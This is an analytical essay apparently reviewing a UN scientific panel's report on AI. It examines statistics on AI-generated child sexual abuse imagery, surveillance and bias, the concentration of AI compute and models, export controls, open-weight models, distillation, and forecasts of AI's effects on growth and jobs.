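AI tools can turn an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual image. The panel says this happened to an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries in one year. The number comes from household surveys, as UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) explains. In each country, interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17. Researchers then scaled up the results, roughly as

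children affected = Σ (share reporting it × share online × number of children)

with one term for each country. In some countries, 1 in 25 children reported such an image. That is about 40 children out of 1,000, with a margin of error of at least 1.2 percentage points either way, so a national figure is only approximate. The total is probably too low, since children can't report images they have never seen, and some won't tell an interviewer.

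The panel places all 11 countries in the global South, which seems to be a mistake. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) names ten countries from the same research project, including Serbia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it removed, counts the number of files, not the number of children. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

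The panel says AI-generated child sexual abuse material is "increasing exponentially". That is true of videos, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 in the Internet Watch Foundation's count, but the total grew by only about 15%. Still images appear to have fallen by about a third, from 6,994 to 4,586, based on the charity's figures. Offenders may have switched to video as better tools appeared, according to its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The count also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports, the page notes, so it can't show how much material exists.

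AI material was also a small part of the charity's work in 2025. It featured in 491 reports, compared with 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. But 65% of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, against 43% of other criminal videos. A child in a manipulated picture is a real victim even if the scene never happened, and UNICEF wants every government to treat AI-generated sexual images of children as abuse material.

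### Why the panel opposes a complete ban for minors

The panel argues that banning minors from all use of generative AI would block useful applications in education and healthcare, and wouldn't protect adults. Both points have some support. A well-designed AI tutor can help a student, and in the Science experiments, flattery made participants, who were 38 years old on average, less willing to apologise. About one in ten children in UNICEF's survey turned to AI for advice about their worries, and a ban might drive some of them to less careful services.

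But this is an argument against a total ban, and most of the measures the panel describes are narrower. They would verify ages and restrict risky features for younger users. A country could keep sexualised companions away from 14-year-olds and still let them use a mathematics tutor. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because adults would also have to prove their age. The panel prefers legal incentives for companies to build safer systems, and tests that cover whole conversations. Such tests matter because a chatbot can handle a single question about self-harm well and still fail after weeks of role-play.

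### Watching everyone

Cameras and phones have recorded people for decades, but somebody had to look at the recordings. If one guard can watch ten screens, a city with 1,000 cameras needs 100 guards on duty at all times, or about 420 staff on 40-hour weeks. Governments couldn't pay enough people to watch everyone, so they had to choose whom to watch, even where the law didn't require them to. Software can search all the footage for a face, and a language model can read and summarise millions of messages. Adding another person then takes almost no extra money, so a government can watch everyone and choose its targets later. The panel calls this "population-scale" monitoring and warns that companies can do it too.

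At that scale, even a low error rate produces many false matches. If cameras scan a million passers-by, 100 of whom are wanted, and correctly flag 90 of those but wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else, they produce about 1,000 false matches, or about 11 for every correct one. An officer who treats a match as proof will therefore usually stop the wrong person.

The American Civil Liberties Union has documented at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition, according to a note in the panel's references. Nearly all of those arrested were Black. The software may make more errors on Black faces, police databases may contain more of them, or police may use the tool more often against Black suspects. Each problem needs a different remedy, and more accurate software would fix only the first. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches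 the police made.

### How a biased system discriminates

A program that learns from past decisions also learns their unfairness. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police send 60% of their patrols to the first and therefore record 60% of crimes there. A program that assigns patrols according to recorded crime will keep sending 60% to the first district indefinitely, and the new records will seem to justify that split. Removing race from the data doesn't solve this if the district predicts race well.

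People discriminate too, so software should be compared with the officials or lenders it replaces. Software applies one rule to everyone, which spreads any bias further but also makes it easier to detect. An auditor can submit thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which would be impractical with a human lender. But the auditor needs access to the system, and the panel says many systems that make decisions about people are too opaque for those they harm to get a remedy in court.

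### Assessing the effect on rights beforehand

The panel favours human rights impact assessments, among other remedies. Before releasing a system, a company or public body works out whose rights the system could affect, how badly, and how likely that is, and changes the design accordingly. It then checks the results once the system is in use. A child rights impact assessment does the same for children, whom many AI rules don't mention. For a companion chatbot, assessors might examine what happens when a 13-year-old lies about their age, or mentions self-harm in the tenth week of a role-play. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators require tests for flattery before release.

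There is little evidence that such assessments work. The panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human rights considerations guided the decisions. This suggests that regulators can apply the approach, but it doesn't show that the approach reduces harm. One of the panel's sources on child rights assessments is by Sonia Livingstone, a panel member. She has relevant expertise, but the panel's use of a member's own work makes independent evidence more important.

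A company that assesses its own product has a reason to find little wrong with it, especially if fixing a problem would make users less likely to return. Publishing the assessment and letting outsiders repeat the tests would both help. An assessment can't help much when a police force wants to watch everyone and the system works as intended. People then need a law that forbids such surveillance and a court that will enforce it.

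## How AI concentrates power in a few firms and countries

Nearly all of the companies that build the strongest AI models are in the United States or China. Most governments can pass a law against mass surveillance that binds their own police, but the law gives them no control over these companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its executive summary that this concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". UN Secretary-General António Guterres named the concentration of AI power among the report's main takeaways, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

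The panel conflates three problems. A dominant company can overcharge its customers. Whoever controls AI may gain political power over citizens. A supplier or its government can cut off a country that relies on foreign AI. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### From chip-making machines to chatbots

The AI supply chain begins with machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light because its very short wavelength allows finer patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture the most advanced chips. (As a UN body, the panel gives TSMC's location only as "East Asia".) NVIDIA, an American company, designs most AI chips and pays TSMC to make them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft install the chips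 in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it to train models and then sell access to them, often through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

According to the panel, ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA each have at least 80% of their global market. In each of the markets for cloud services, API access to models and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), the three largest companies together have over 60%. A customer who dislikes the terms of a company with 80% of the market has almost no alternative, whereas three companies with 20% each may still compete hard.

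Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, puts NVIDIA's share of the world's AI compute at over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The panel's higher figure for NVIDIA probably leaves out chips that companies design for their own data centres.

Scale helps at every stage because a company has to spend a great deal before it sells anything:

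average cost = F/n + c

The average cost of a product is the upfront cost divided by the number of units sold, plus the cost of making each unit. The company that sells the most therefore has the lowest average cost, so it can undercut its rivals and sell even more. ASML's upfront cost is decades of research, and it sells few machines because only a few chipmakers need them. A second supplier would struggle to earn back its investment.

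TSMC also benefits from practice. Some chips on every silicon wafer have defects, and a factory learns to avoid them by making more wafers. If a hypothetical wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 chips, each working chip costs $667 when half of them work and $417 when 80% do. A newcomer that matched TSMC's price would lose money until it caught up. NVIDIA also has an advantage in software, because programmers have spent years writing code for its chips. A large cloud company can keep expensive chips busy by renting them to another customer when one has no work for them.

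The upfront cost of an AI model is mostly research and training. A model that costs $1 billion to develop costs $10 per user if it has 100 million users, but $1,000 per user if it has one million. The upfront cost also keeps rising. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has nearly doubled every year since 2019. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion.

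Companies' share of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues counted rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The performance of leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' systems. The largest public system had only 22% of the performance of Colossus.

### Measuring concentration by country

The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies accounted for 91% of notable models.

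Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentages. It reaches 10,000 when one party has everything. Treating the rest of the world as one block gives

compute: 75² + 15² + 10² = 5,950

models: 55.14² + 32.71² + 12.15² ≈ 4,260

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same value, about 1.7 for compute and 2.3 for models. Treating the rest of the world as one block makes little difference. If ten countries shared the remaining 10% of compute equally, the index would fall only to 5,860.

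The underlying data are rougher than the index suggests. Pilz and colleagues listed the systems they could find, which they think contained 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. The panel's executive summary calls these "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers", omitting the word "known", which appears in the body. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses similar data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses so little. Even so, the American share is probably about right. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate made by a quite different method, using customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

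The model counts don't match the panel's source. The panel cites Stanford HAI, which counted 50 American models, 30 Chinese ones and nine from the other places listed. Stanford HAI used a February 2026 copy of Epoch AI's growing database, and the panel may have used a later one. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the index would be about 4,400 with Stanford HAI's numbers. A bigger weakness is that Epoch AI chooses "notable" models by hand, and a count gives a small research model the same weight as one that a billion people use.

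The index also can't show who owns the computers or who may use them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25%. If the other four split the rest of the 71% about evenly, an index by owner comes to about 1,200. Under their 2023 guidelines, US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. So most of the world's AI compute is in one country, but no company is close to controlling it. The index by owner matters more to a start-up looking for cheap computing power, while the index by country matters more to a foreign government worried about an order from Washington.

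OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute rather than owning it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its central estimates of the compute used by these two companies and the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and SpaceX add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the world total. The H100 is a widely used NVIDIA chip.

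### Market power and high prices

The panel is inconsistent about whether concentration already raises prices. It writes in one place that concentration "can allow firms to charge significant rents", meaning profits above what competition would permit, but in its chapter on the economy it writes that concentration is generating rents "that even non-AI firms must pay". It gives no prices or profit margins in either place.

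Theory suggests where to look for them. In a standard model in which companies compete by choosing how much to produce, the average profit margin is

(price − cost of one more unit) / price = H/ε

where H is the Herfindahl index by company divided by 10,000, and ε measures how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. If ε is 2, a market where one company has 80% should have an average margin of at least 32%, while one with an index of 1,200 should have a margin of 6%. High profits should therefore arise mainly at ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA rather than among the cloud companies. Prices alone can't confirm this, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and a shortage raises prices even when there are many sellers.

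NVIDIA's customers also have some power. Epoch AI notes that four or five of them provide about half of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. They can afford to design their own chips, and Google already gets most of its compute from chips it designed. Broadcom, which supplies these custom chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

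There is less sign of excessive profits from models. The panel's charts show that the leading AI companies had annualised revenue of about $73 billion in 2026, while the five big cloud companies were investing at a rate of about $650 billion a year. The comparison is loose, since data centres last for years and serve other customers too. But companies seem to be spending heavily to win a market rather than exploiting one they have already won. High prices could still follow if most competitors drop out.

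### Political power and "authoritarian capture"

The panel doesn't define "authoritarian capture". Its closest statement in the body is that concentrated access to computing and data creates "a risk for authoritarianism". Both references for that risk are works of political argument, which can explain how concentrated AI might weaken a democracy but don't measure whether it has. They are *Technofeudalism* (2024), a book by Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, and *Technofascism* (2026), an article by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, a member of the panel.

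The panel also connects concentration with surveillance, and here the logic is less simple than it looks. Suppose a government makes an abusive request to n companies, and each independently refuses with probability r. Then

chance that at least one agrees = 1 − rⁿ

chance that all agree = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each company has a 50% chance of agreeing to a government's request, independently of the others, going from three companies to ten raises the chance that at least one agrees from 88% to 99.9%, and cuts the chance that all agree from 12.5% to 0.1%. More competition could therefore make surveillance easier to buy, since a police force that wants to search its camera footage for faces needs only one supplier. But a government that wants every chatbot to repeat its version of a massacre needs every company to agree, which is easier when there are few. In practice, companies under the same government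 may all give in together, so the number of countries matters too.

There is some evidence that governments can already influence chatbots' answers. According to the panel, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight et al., 2026) compared 37 countries and found that models rate those with tighter media control more favourably. A government doesn't need its own AI company for this, because models learn from the text its media publish. If most of the world uses the same few models, the same slant reaches all their users.

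Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators, is harder to measure. According to Stanford HAI, industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI has risen from 13% to 37% (about 38 of 102 witnesses in 2025), while academics' share has fallen to 15%. Testifying gives companies access to lawmakers but not necessarily control over them, and lawmakers have good reason to question the people who build the systems. Governments do depend on companies for knowledge, though. Stanford HAI puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone.

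Control is also concentrated inside companies. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it set out a structure that gives outside shareholders almost no say. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. A single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which wouldn't reduce their voting power. The arrangement ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

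Such a structure can protect both cautious decisions, such as holding back a dangerous model, and reckless ones from investors who want faster profits. It lets a few people decide who may use one of the world's strongest models, though this isn't evidence that anybody has abused that power. Governments can still overrule them, as the US government did in June.

### Access that somebody else can withdraw

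There is much more direct evidence that a supplier's government can cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, the day the panel published its report. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

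A foreign hospital that relied on either model would have lost service in this episode, whatever Washington's motive. The panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, so even a justified safety measure in one country can suddenly cut off service in another. The panel also worries about one country using AI to coerce another, and mentions "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", but the episode doesn't show Washington doing this.

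How much this costs depends on the alternatives. Suppose a tax authority gains $100,000 a day from a foreign model, and each year there is a 20% chance of losing it for 19 days, as long as the June withdrawal lasted. The expected loss is

0.2 × 19 × $100,000 = $380,000 a year

If the authority keeps a second model ready that is 80% as useful, the expected loss falls to $76,000. The backup removes most of that loss, provided the same government can't withdraw both models.

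Countries depend on others at every stage of the supply chain, but some kinds of access are easier to withdraw than others. A company can switch off an API within hours. A ban on chip exports works more slowly, because buyers keep the chips they already have, and smugglers get around it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which US rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI.

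These leaks help explain why estimates of China's share differ. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise that share by three or four percentage points, bringing it close to the 10% in the customs data.

Most countries have far fewer alternatives than China. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador and a co-chair of the Geneva meeting on AI, said developing countries fear they may never catch up, as Kawamori reported in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. Countries with access to foreign models, cloud services and data may still lose practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems fit local needs, according to the panel. The panel adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions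 on governing AI, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

Building a data centre at home solves only part of the problem. McNeil (2026) points out in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that a domestic company may still run it with NVIDIA chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

### Open-weight models as a counterweight

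Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the developer can't take the model back. The panel compares four degrees of openness:

| Type of model | What others receive | Control that others gain | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
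| Open-weight | The finished parameters | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The parameters and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development | The whole process of development | Maximum | Almost none |

Outsiders gain control gradually as a model becomes more open, but the developer loses nearly all ability to limit misuse as soon as it releases the parameters. Users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it. On the panel's ratings, a company that has already released the parameters gives up little more by publishing the training data, while outsiders can better check and reproduce its work. One exception is data that would itself help someone cause harm. Stanford HAI found that developers rarely share that much, and that they released 80 of the 95 notable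 models of 2025 without the training code.

Open-weight models work against all three problems, though not equally well. They limit prices, because a customer will pay for a closed model at most

the cost of running an open model + the value of the closed model's lead

Open-weight models make it harder for any government to control every chatbot, and they are a good backup if a supplier withdraws access. But a police force can also run one without any company's permission.

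How good a backup open-weight models are depends on how far they trail the best closed models. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's October study *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

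Three months sounds short, but models improve quickly. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks

2^(−L/3.6)

times as long as the leader can. That is 56% for a lag of three months and 29% for six and a half. When the best public model manages 27-hour tasks half the time, the followers would manage about 15 and 8 hours. This is only a rough conversion, since neither lag comes from METR's tests. The real gap to the frontier is also wider, because the leading companies have stronger models that they use only internally.

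Open models lag the newest models by a few months, but this hardly weakens them as a backup for a tax office or a clinic, which will seldom need the newest model. In cybersecurity, defenders have only those few months before attackers can download similar abilities. That is too short to clear the backlog of software flaws that Anthropic has reported, which would take maintainers around two years at their recent pace. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but it would leave countries that rely on open models further behind.

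Users of an open-weight model still need chips to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading one copy takes 13 chips. At tens of thousands of dollars each, they cost a few hundred thousand dollars in total. Most governments can afford that, but serving a whole population would take many copies. The best open models also come from China, so a country that adopts one to depend less on the United States can keep the version it has downloaded but has to rely on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones.

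### The dispute over distillation

US officials object to how Chinese developers have stayed so close. Distillation means training a model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many questions x, collects its answers y, and adjusts the student to raise

Σ log P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer. This can be far cheaper than learning by trial and error, because each answer shows a complete solution and not just whether an attempt was right. The student's developer avoids part of the upfront cost that keeps most competitors out of the market.

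On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Kimi's developer Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the US-China gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

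If Chinese open-weight models are strong mainly because of distillation, they depend on access to the closed models they compete with, and American companies could widen the gap by restricting that access. This would give those companies a commercial reason to keep their best models from foreign customers, which would make dependence worse. If distillation is only one factor, restrictions would achieve much less. A distilled model can overtake the model it learned from, especially if its developer adds other training, but pure copying usually leaves it behind. American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which suggests that Chinese developers do more than copy. A better test will come if American companies manage to block most distillation, because the lag should then grow within a few months if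 the US official is right.

### Is competition already eroding the concentration?

The optimistic case is based on how similarly the leading American and Chinese models perform. The Next Web (2026) reports that the United States spends 23 times as much as China on private AI investment. Yet on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, the best American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one, from ByteDance, scored 1,464.

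Stanford HAI describes this lead as 2.7%, which is 39 points divided by 1,464. The percentage means little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. What the 39 points do imply is how often people would prefer the American model's answer:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

That is close to even odds. A company that charged much more for such a small advantage would lose many customers, although differences that seem small in a chat can be larger on long tasks.

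Hardware, by contrast, is becoming more concentrated. The five big American cloud companies raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% to 71% in less than two years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to invest in the next generation.

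Both trends can continue for some time, because matching an existing top model takes less compute than building a better one. Competition is therefore a reasonable answer to the worry about high prices, at least for models, but it does much less to reduce dependence on other countries. A ministry in Nairobi, for example, can choose among several excellent American models, yet a single US government order could cut off its access to all of them.

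### Shared compute and a global fund

The UN was worried about unequal access to computing power before the panel existed. In 2024 its advisory body on AI found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, Fortune (2024) reported. This is implausible unless China is not counted as a developing country. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions proposals for international computing facilities and shared research centres.

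The panel writes that developing AI now takes so much data, money, computing power, energy and talent that countries may have to form coalitions to pool them. It adds that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, "may help", and suggests cheaper API access and computing credits for local developers. It doesn't say how large the fund should be or who should control it.

Competing at the frontier would require a supercomputer whose hardware alone now costs around $20 billion, if the cost of the leading one has kept growing 1.9-fold a year since March 2025. Twenty countries could pay $1 billion each, but they would have to pay nearly twice as much the following year to keep their place, and most of the money would go to NVIDIA and TSMC. Buying enough chips to adapt and run open-weight models would cost a small fraction of what the supercomputer would, and would do more for a health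 service that needs a dependable system in its own language.

McNeil's main objection is that the fund could deepen dependence if the dominant companies contribute their own computing credits, models and training. He also criticises the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. The General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy, so that criticism is better directed at the governments that wrote the mandate. But his main objection is convincing, because donors can withdraw credits. If the fund instead took cash and bought chips for public institutions, the hardware would keep working after a supplier stopped selling, and the institutions could run whichever open model suited them.

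## Effects on jobs, growth and the environment

Buying chips and running its own models doesn't by itself raise a country's output. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds good evidence that AI speeds up well-defined tasks such as writing and coding, but says researchers can't yet tell whether these gains will raise output across an economy.

### Why faster tasks may not raise productivity

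AI saves money only on the tasks it affects, so a rough estimate of its effect on the whole economy is

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If AI cuts costs by 15% in 5% of the economy, overall productivity rises by 0.75%. A large saving on a small share of tasks is therefore easy to miss in national statistics.

Reorganisation also takes time, as it did when factories adopted electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft, and belts carried its power to every machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But this often required a new building and retrained workers,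 so productivity didn't surge until the 1920s in American factories that had begun using electricity in the 1880s.

Economists call the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and ten of them then spend a year reorganising the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity drops by 10% because statisticians mostly don't count a better way of working as output. If the 100 employees make 115 units a year afterwards, productivity is 15% higher than at the start. Statisticians do count data centres as investment, so a building boom can raise GDP before any user of AI has become more productive.

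The J-curve explains how fast technical progress and weak productivity can coexist. It doesn't show that productivity will rise, because a useful technology at the bottom of its curve looks much like one that does very little.

### Growth forecasts on one scale

The forecasts the panel cites are hard to compare because some give a total over ten years and others an annual rate. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain) by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's method but assumes that AI affects more occupations and affects them more strongly.

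For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, among others. In reporting their main productivity result, the panel writes that AI will contribute roughly 1.2% a year by 2030, but its footnote gives 1.2% as total productivity growth. The footnote is correct, because respondents were forecasting the overall growth rate, whatever its cause. That rate was already 0.97% in 2025.

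The economists therefore expected an acceleration of only about 0.2 percentage points, or nearly 0.4 points if measured against the US Congressional Budget Office's projection of 0.82%. The panel's wording implies that AI's contribution would be 17 times Acemoglu's estimate, while the survey implies roughly three to five times.

At the other extreme, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the economy could be growing by 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

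| Forecast | What it measures | Annual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI's addition to total factor productivity | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | AI's addition to US productivity and GDP by 2035 | About 0.15 points |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' median | Rise in total factor productivity growth from 2025 to 2030 | About 0.2 points |
| OECD | AI's addition to labour productivity in highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
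| Goldman Sachs | AI's addition to world GDP, 7% over ten years | About 0.7 points |
| Aschenbrenner | Total economic growth | 30% or more |

The forecasts use different measures, so small differences between rows mean little. The panel says the forecasts "span an order of magnitude", which is true of Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's but not if Aschenbrenner's is included. An economy growing 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after a decade.

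Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for annual GDP growth around 2050 was 3.5%, compared with 2.5% overall. Their reasons included shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that earlier technologies such as electricity took to raise productivity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

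AI has advanced very quickly since the survey closed in February 2026, so the economists might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance. That alone wouldn't raise their growth forecasts much, because they expected only one extra percentage point of growth even if the scenario came true.

### How output could rise while wages fall

The panel also cites a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines can do more than about 80% of tasks. The panel gives no time span for the tenfold rise.

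A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose machines can do a share Φ of all tasks and only people can do the rest. K is the amount of work the machines can do and L the amount people can do. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, output might be

Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

and the wage, which is the extra output from a little more labour, is Y²(1 − Φ)²/L². With K = 4 and L = 1, automation has these effects:

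| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, automation helps workers. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and their work becomes more valuable because it limits output. Later, too many people compete for the remaining tasks. Once 80% of tasks are automated, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine, so employers won't pay the worker more than the machine costs.

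More machines can postpone this. If K doubles to 8, the wage at 80% automation is 2.8 instead of 1.0, because the remaining human tasks are scarce again. Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If machines eventually do everything, more investment can't keep wages up, because no scarce human task is left. Korinek and Suh's bleak result therefore depends on full automation. If people always keep some tasks that machines can't do, wages could keep rising.

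In the bleak case, the gains go to people who own machines rather than to people who live on wages. Governments that rely on taxing wages would also lose revenue just as more people needed support. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected a milder outcome. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that the richest tenth of US households would own 80% of the wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023.

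### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The panel compares a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI with near-zero effects in Denmark. It takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. The two studies measured different things, so they don't support that conclusion.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. The shortfall is

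1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

On data to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was mostly in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

This pattern would fit with AI replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18% to 9%. Employment in exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. It has since fallen by 30 percentage points relative to other occupations, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. In a large government survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was about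 2%, compared with 13% in the payroll data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are left out.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared people who use chatbots with similar people who don't. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their estimate is

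effect = (change among users) − (change among non-users)

which removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects above 2%. They made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't, and found no difference in hiring, employment or total wages.

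But young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, though no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at other workplaces. Danish institutions don't obviously explain the different results, since hiring and firing cost little there, as in the United States.

Something else, such as disrupted education or remote work, may have hurt young workers in both countries. Or the Danish method may miss part of AI's effect. If firms that haven't adopted chatbots also stop hiring beginners because they expect to need fewer, the difference between the two groups stays at zero. Timing could also matter, because the Danish records end in December 2024, when AI agents could do much less.

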